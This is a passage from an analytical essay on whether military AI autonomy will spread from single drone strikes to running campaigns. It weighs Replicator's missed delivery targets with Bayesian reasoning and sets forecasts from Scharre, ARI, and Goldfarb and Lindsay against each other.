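Replicator 1 delivered hundreds of machines by its deadline instead of thousands, and Congress looks likely to approve only a small part of the request for its successor. These shortfalls count against the forecast that autonomy will spread from single attacks to the running of campaigns only if the supply of drones drives that spread, so the reasons for expecting it need to be examined first.

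### Why some analysts expect creep

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre describes a self-reinforcing competition. One side sends a drone swarm that changes too fast for human defenders to follow, and the defenders respond with more autonomy. As software takes over more tasks, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, people can no longer supervise everything it does. They "will be forced to trust the AI system", he writes.

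In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared this with stock trading, where programs act within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. He fears a "flash war" that escalates in ways people struggle to control. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices collapse, but nobody could do the same for two armies. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, recalls that Robert Work, the official who turned UCLASS into a tanker, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but faster ones. Fear of being slower might lead a military to hand decisions to software it distrusts.

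Jamming and the number of drones in use add to the pressure for more autonomy, and CSIS analysts conclude that "software is the only way out." According to CSIS, most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and many crash or drift off course without it. Ukraine also uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. One small drone strike takes three to six people, so 2,000 strikes at once would take 6,000 to 12,000.

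A contributor to Small Wars Journal goes further, citing a DARPA finding that one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time. At that ratio, 19 people could manage 2,000 drones, but the contributor considers even this too modest. He or she calls artificial general intelligence for warfare, meaning software about as capable as people across the whole job, "inevitable" and says it might arrive before Christmas. Even if it did, commanders would still have to decide how much authority to give the software.

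Not all of these pressures lead upward. Jamming shifts decisions to single machines that have lost contact with headquarters, and a lone drone cannot run a campaign. Speed matters most where seconds count, as in missile defense, while a campaign staff usually has hours or days. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* likewise argues for removing people only from "a specific class of decisions" in which the speed gap between attack and defense is becoming decisive, and it accepts that people "add real value" in planning. Large numbers create the most direct upward pressure, because someone has to divide the machines among tasks, but this pressure also depends most on deliveries.

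*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that as "procurement commitments deepen", it will become harder to ensure afterwards that people can keep pace with warfare. It adds that short decision times and trust in machines already turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". If ARI is right, late deliveries should slow creep, so Replicator's record is more relevant to ARI's forecast than to Scharre's.

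### Why others expect people to keep the higher decisions

The best-developed opposing argument comes from Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech, a former naval intelligence officer. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, while judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Software might estimate an 80 percent chance that a line of trucks is carrying ammunition, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to justify a strike beside a hospital.

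Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise demand for human judgment because prediction and judgment are used together, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. How far a machine can replace people depends on how much data there is and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
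| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

This scheme does not follow the levels of war. Supplying a campaign is operational work, yet it falls in the box where machines do best, while choosing a target in a single attack is tactical and can fall in the box where automation is risky. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, software will spread wherever data are good and goals are clear, rather than moving up from tactics to campaigns to strategy. It could reach parts of a campaign headquarters before it does much of the shooting.

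In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) concluded that relying on AI would "make the human element in war even more important, not less". Lindsay repeated the argument in March 2026, after American forces had used AI in Venezuela and Iran. In *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, published in The Conversation, he explained that planners had used Anthropic's Claude model inside the Maven targeting system to sort information and set priorities. He wrote that "commanders still command" and that large numbers of people had to design, check, repair and protect those systems.

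T.S. Allen, who ran Replicator 1, reached a similar view. At the Brookings event in August 2025, he said that current AI performs very poorly in situations unlike its training data, and that war is full of such situations. He expected machines to handle more of the work of killing a tank, while "human judgment will, if anything, become more important" in deciding to send the weapon.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory makes an exception for cases where a commander can define in advance what to do under each condition. One act of judgment can then cover many cases, and decisions become more concentrated at the top. For example, the officer defending two beaches could tell the software to hold 50 drones back and send the rest wherever most landing ships gather. The software would then divide a force between beaches, which is campaign work, although the main judgment was hers. Its orders would go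 out unless an officer stopped them, so this would count as creep. Goldfarb and Lindsay could fairly reply that she had made the decision. The two sides might therefore disagree about a headquarters even if both understood exactly how it worked.

*Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, takes a middle position, arguing that as autonomy increases, judgment shifts from the moment of action into system design and policy, and the main loss is the chance to deliberate on the spot. That loss could be serious, because an enemy that learned the officer's rule could gather empty ships off the northern beach and land in the south. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of response, writing that a savvy adversary will "change the problem".

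Commanders can also take decisions back from machines. Scharre recalls that in 2003 the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its automation left operators unsure what the system was doing. After the second shootdown, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre presents this as a warning, but it is also evidence that the military can quickly pull back automation after a failure.

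Both sides agree that people matter, but they disagree mainly about whether people will have time to use their judgment. The answer probably differs by task. The argument that combat moves too fast for human judgment is strong for defending against a swarm and much weaker for choosing where to fight next week.

### Four readings of the shortfall

Missed delivery targets count most against upward creep if they show that American military institutions slow down everything, including autonomy. Replicator was late even though it had the Deputy Secretary's backing and nearly finished products. Software that ran campaigns would probably face more resistance, because it would take authority away from senior officers. It would also have to work across services that prefer their own systems. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place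 in the budget. Yet the Navy, the Air Force and the Army are each building their own version of the network it is meant to support. Scharre, who expects creep over decades, also blames slow adoption of AI on "sclerotic bureaucracies", slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change.

Newer companies have had these problems too. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* describes a 2025 Army memo on a communications system that Anduril, Palantir and others were modernizing. The memo rated the system "very high risk", partly because the Army could not control who saw what. But the same institutions have adopted some headquarters software quickly. Claude was only a few years old when planners used it in the Iran war. Lindsay attributes this speed to decades of earlier investment in targeting, which suggests that the institutions' record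 in buying drones is a poor guide to how fast they would adopt planning software.

Alternatively, the shortfall may show only a delay. Thousands of Replicator systems were already on contract at the deadline and may have arrived since. A delay would affect near-term forecasts much more than distant ones. Suppose that, from the start of 2028, there is a 4 percent chance each year that a headquarters will hand campaign decisions to software. The chance that this happens by the end of 2035 is about 28 percent, or about 18 percent if the yearly chance begins three years later. By the end of 2060, the corresponding figures are 74 and 71 percent.

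This probably describes the hardware well, but a delay can also change the result. After years of argument, UCLASS became a tanker. By ARI's reasoning, delay also gives Congress and the Pentagon time to write rules before large purchases make those rules harder to enforce. The delay therefore matters more for a prediction of creep within ten years than for one within forty.

It could also be that delivery counts measure only purchasing, not who makes decisions. They don't show, for example, how often officers overrule a planning program. If Replicator had delivered 2,000 Switchblades on time, operators would presumably still have chosen the targets, and campaign staffs would have planned as before. The Drone Dominance Program could also meet its full target without changing who makes these decisions.

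Deliveries are a weak measure of upward creep because they count purchases rather than delegation, but they could still help to cause creep. A few people with a radio can manage ten drones, while a unit with a thousand needs software to divide the work. Troops who use autonomous machines every day will also learn to trust them or learn why they shouldn't.

Replicator's missed targets would best support upward creep if they showed that coordination software was the bottleneck, because that would give the Pentagon a reason to automate coordination. Aditi Kumar, formerly of DIU, said at Brookings that thousands of machines were not much help to a commander who had to orchestrate them, and that the technology becomes much more complex beyond about 30 systems. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that Replicator's troubles taught leaders that hardware is secondary to software. But it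 misstates Replicator's goal as hundreds of thousands of one-way drones by 2028, so it is weak evidence of what leaders learned.

This reading has three problems. Late orders and late funding explain the missing machines better than software does. A bottleneck may also go unsolved, because the Pentagon can avoid it by buying simpler drones, as it seems to be doing with Drone Dominance. Finally, the problem Kumar described is mostly tactical.

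The delay and purchasing readings fit the record best. The bottleneck reading explains the trials reasonably well but the delivery count poorly. The institutional reading would be much stronger if headquarters software had been as late as the drones.

### What a missed target does to the odds

Bayes' rule can show how much the shortfall should change confidence in a forecast. It compares how likely the shortfall would be if the forecast were true with how likely it would be if the forecast were false. Suppose the forecast is that by 2040 at least one American headquarters will let software issue campaign orders unless an officer stops them. All the inputs here are illustrative.

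Start with a probability of 0.5. Assume that Replicator had a 70 percent chance of missing its target if creep is coming and an 85 percent chance if it is not. The gap could exist because a military on its way to delegating campaigns would probably want autonomous machines more and push harder to get them. The probability after the miss is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.35 / 0.775 ≈ 0.45.

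Missing the delivery targets lowers the probability of upward creep by only five points, and the starting probability matters far more. A starting probability of 0.2 would fall to about 0.17, and one of 0.8 would fall to about 0.77.

The same assumptions imply that Replicator had a 30 percent chance of meeting its target if creep were coming and a 15 percent chance if not, so meeting it would have raised the probability of creep from 0.5 to 0.67. Few people would become that much more confident that software will run campaigns because the Army received 2,000 Switchblades on time. If that increase is too large, then the assumed 70 and 85 percent chances of missing the target are too far apart.

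The general record on American weapons suggests that missed delivery targets are normal. Hicks allowed two years for Replicator, while GAO puts the average for a major program at more than 12. None of the six earlier uncrewed programs has yet put an aircraft into regular service. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, called Replicator's delays "totally predictable".

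Late budgets would have delayed Replicator whether or not software was going to run campaigns later, so its missed target is weak evidence against upward creep. Under Bayes' rule, the effect of a miss on the probability of creep depends on the ratio between the chance of a miss with creep coming and the chance without it. If those chances were 95 and 97 percent, a probability of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.495, and if they were equal, it would not change. This holds even though a miss was never certain. The Army delivered nearly 1,500 Launched Effects in under a year, and the 12-year average exaggerates the difficulty of buying nearly finished drones because it covers ships and jets that companies designed from scratch.

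Bryan Clark testified in 2023, shortly after Replicator's launch. In *Outside Perspectives on the DoD's Replicator Program*, he found "little evidence" that the Pentagon could field thousands of useful systems in two years. He also urged it to invest in AI-enabled command software that could combine sensors, commanders and weapons in new ways. In most missions, he said, "increasing operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than to improve it". Clark was recommending a policy, not forecasting creep, but his testimony shows that missing a delivery target is compatible with automating more of command.

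A ratio between 0.9 and 1 seems more reasonable than the 0.82 in the first example. That would leave the probability between 0.47 and 0.5.

Applying the first ratio again for each earlier failure would also be a mistake. Seven misses, counting Replicator and the six older programs, would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.20 only if each were independent evidence, but the older programs were closely related. Someone who already knows that the Pentagon often delays or drops uncrewed aircraft learns little from another case. The CCA program's punctual milestones call for the same caution, because a jet flying on schedule is not much evidence that software will choose where to fight.

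### The readings on the three scales

Each reading has different implications for the number of machines, what each one decides, and the level of war at which software decides.

| Reading | Number of machines | What each machine decides | Level at which software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions slow everything | Grows slowly | Grows slowly | Rises slowly, if the same offices control planning software |
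| Delay only | Reaches the same total later | Little change | Rises as forecast, but later |
| Purchasing only | Direct evidence of a shortfall | No evidence | No evidence |
| Coordination bottleneck | Large fleets are hard to use | More pressure for autonomy | More pressure within single engagements, perhaps above them |

The shortfall is good evidence only about how many systems were delivered. The useful evidence about onboard autonomy comes from tests. The CCAs showed more cooperation in autumn 2026 than Replicator's drones had in 2024, although the Air Force had far fewer CCAs.

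Allen gave the cost of chips as a reason cheap drones may lag in onboard autonomy. A first-person-view drone in Ukraine costs about $1,000, and a chip good enough to guide it to a weak point on a tank would cost about the same, so a fixed budget would buy about half as many drones with the chip as without it. He expected the chip's price to fall within about two years. Until it does, a program can deliver more drones by leaving out autonomy, and a missed delivery target could mean that buyers chose more capable drones.

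The third column depends most on assumptions. Neither Replicator nor the CCA program is known to have delegated decisions above the level of a single engagement, and delivering all of Replicator's machines would not by itself have changed that. The institutional reading applies to this column only if planning software passes through the same slow offices as drones, and the bottleneck reading applies only if coordinating an attack leads to planning a campaign.

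### Creep without drones

A headquarters can automate without buying drones. Software might begin by sorting satellite images and reports. It could then list possible targets, rank them, match them to available jets and missiles, and draft the next day's orders. Officers would check each step at first. As the lists grew, they might approve targets in groups, and eventually a commander might let the orders go out unless someone objected. Crewed jets and Tomahawk missiles could still carry out every strike.

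Part of this sequence already exists. Lindsay cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. He considers planning and intelligence software more important than autonomous weapons. "Decision support systems are where the real action is," he said, according to Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, similarly argues in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that the thing to study is the whole system that lets a military see, decide and strike, rather than the drone.

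A rate of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that humans had too little time to decide. If each target took one officer 20 minutes to review, 1,000 would take about 333 hours, or 42 officers working eight hours each. A large headquarters could manage that, and planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The question is how much time the reviewers actually had. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, many analysts think that shrinking review times increase the risk of error. The article says AI's role is unclear in the American strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause.

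The Pentagon wants more of this software soon, and neither that push nor its risks depend on Replicator's deliveries. The Nation (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy centers on seven projects that are supposed to produce results in months, including AI to support battlefield decisions. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that as such tools become normal across office and mission systems, militaries may trade human consideration for speed.

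Some analysts think the test for delegation misses the most important influence. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that a person who approves only the final strike is involved far too late, because algorithms may already have made the decisions that led to it. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* similarly argues that AI filters what commanders see and so shapes which options look feasible. According to an article on a CSIS website about nuclear policy, the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur, but human involvement will become more important.

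These are fair objections, but staff officers have always shaped their commanders' choices by deciding which plans to present, without taking command. Influence becomes delegation when the commander can no longer tell what the software left out, or has no time to ask. To detect this, an observer would need to compare the options that reached the commander with those the software rejected.

The headquarters route weakens the link between procurement and creep. Suppose creep is equally likely to come through drone fleets or through headquarters software that needs no drones. With the first example's inputs, the chance of a miss would be 70 percent on the drone route and 85 percent on the headquarters route, where it is the same as without creep. The average chance of a miss given creep is then 77.5 percent, so a miss lowers the probability of creep only from 0.5 to 0.48.

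Drones would still affect how much such software could do, because they have no crew aboard to question a strange order. Large fleets could therefore make delegating decisions to software in a headquarters more dangerous without making it more likely.

### Observations that would count strongly

The most useful observations are much more likely if one side is right than if the other is. An observation ten times more likely if creep is coming than if it isn't would raise the probability of creep from 0.45 to about 0.89, and one ten times more likely if creep isn't coming would lower it from 0.45 to about 0.08. The table lists observations that might come near that strength, although the factor of ten is a guess.

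| Observation | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure lets software move forces between sectors unless an officer objects | Strongly for | It meets the test for operational delegation directly |
| Staff approve campaign plans in seconds and miss serious errors that testers planted in them | Strongly for | It separates rubber-stamping from agreement with good plans |
| Planning staffs shrink while the number of operations they run grows | For | Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more demand for skilled people |
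| Commanders have reliable planning software for years, under wartime pressure, and still write the main orders themselves | Strongly against | Capability and pressure would be present without delegation |
| A force delegates campaign decisions, suffers a failure and takes them back for good | Against | It would extend the Patriot precedent to a higher level |
| The Pentagon misses another delivery target | Almost neutral | Delays are common in either case |

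The planted errors matter because a high approval rate is ambiguous. If officers accept 99 percent of a program's plans, the plans may be excellent or the officers may not be reading them. Testers could insert a bad plan, such as one that leaves a port undefended, into an exercise and record whether anyone notices and how long it takes.

If commanders keep writing their own orders because the software is poor, the forecast of upward creep could still come true once the software improves. The evidence against creep would be much stronger if they refused to delegate to software that worked, in a war where speed mattered.

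Missing the Pentagon's new deadlines would reveal little about who makes decisions in a campaign. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth's memo of September 30, 2026, directs the department to prepare a path to the Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. The Army also wants to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system, including resupply boats, by fiscal 2028. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since set nearer deadlines.

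The same plans could produce better evidence. West's office is supposed to coordinate with the services on staffing, and the Army is expanding its career fields for robotics. If the new command asks for more planners and analysts as its fleets grow, that would fit Lindsay's view. If it plans to run larger operations with fewer of them, that would support Scharre's view, though someone would still have to check whether the remaining officers were making the decisions.
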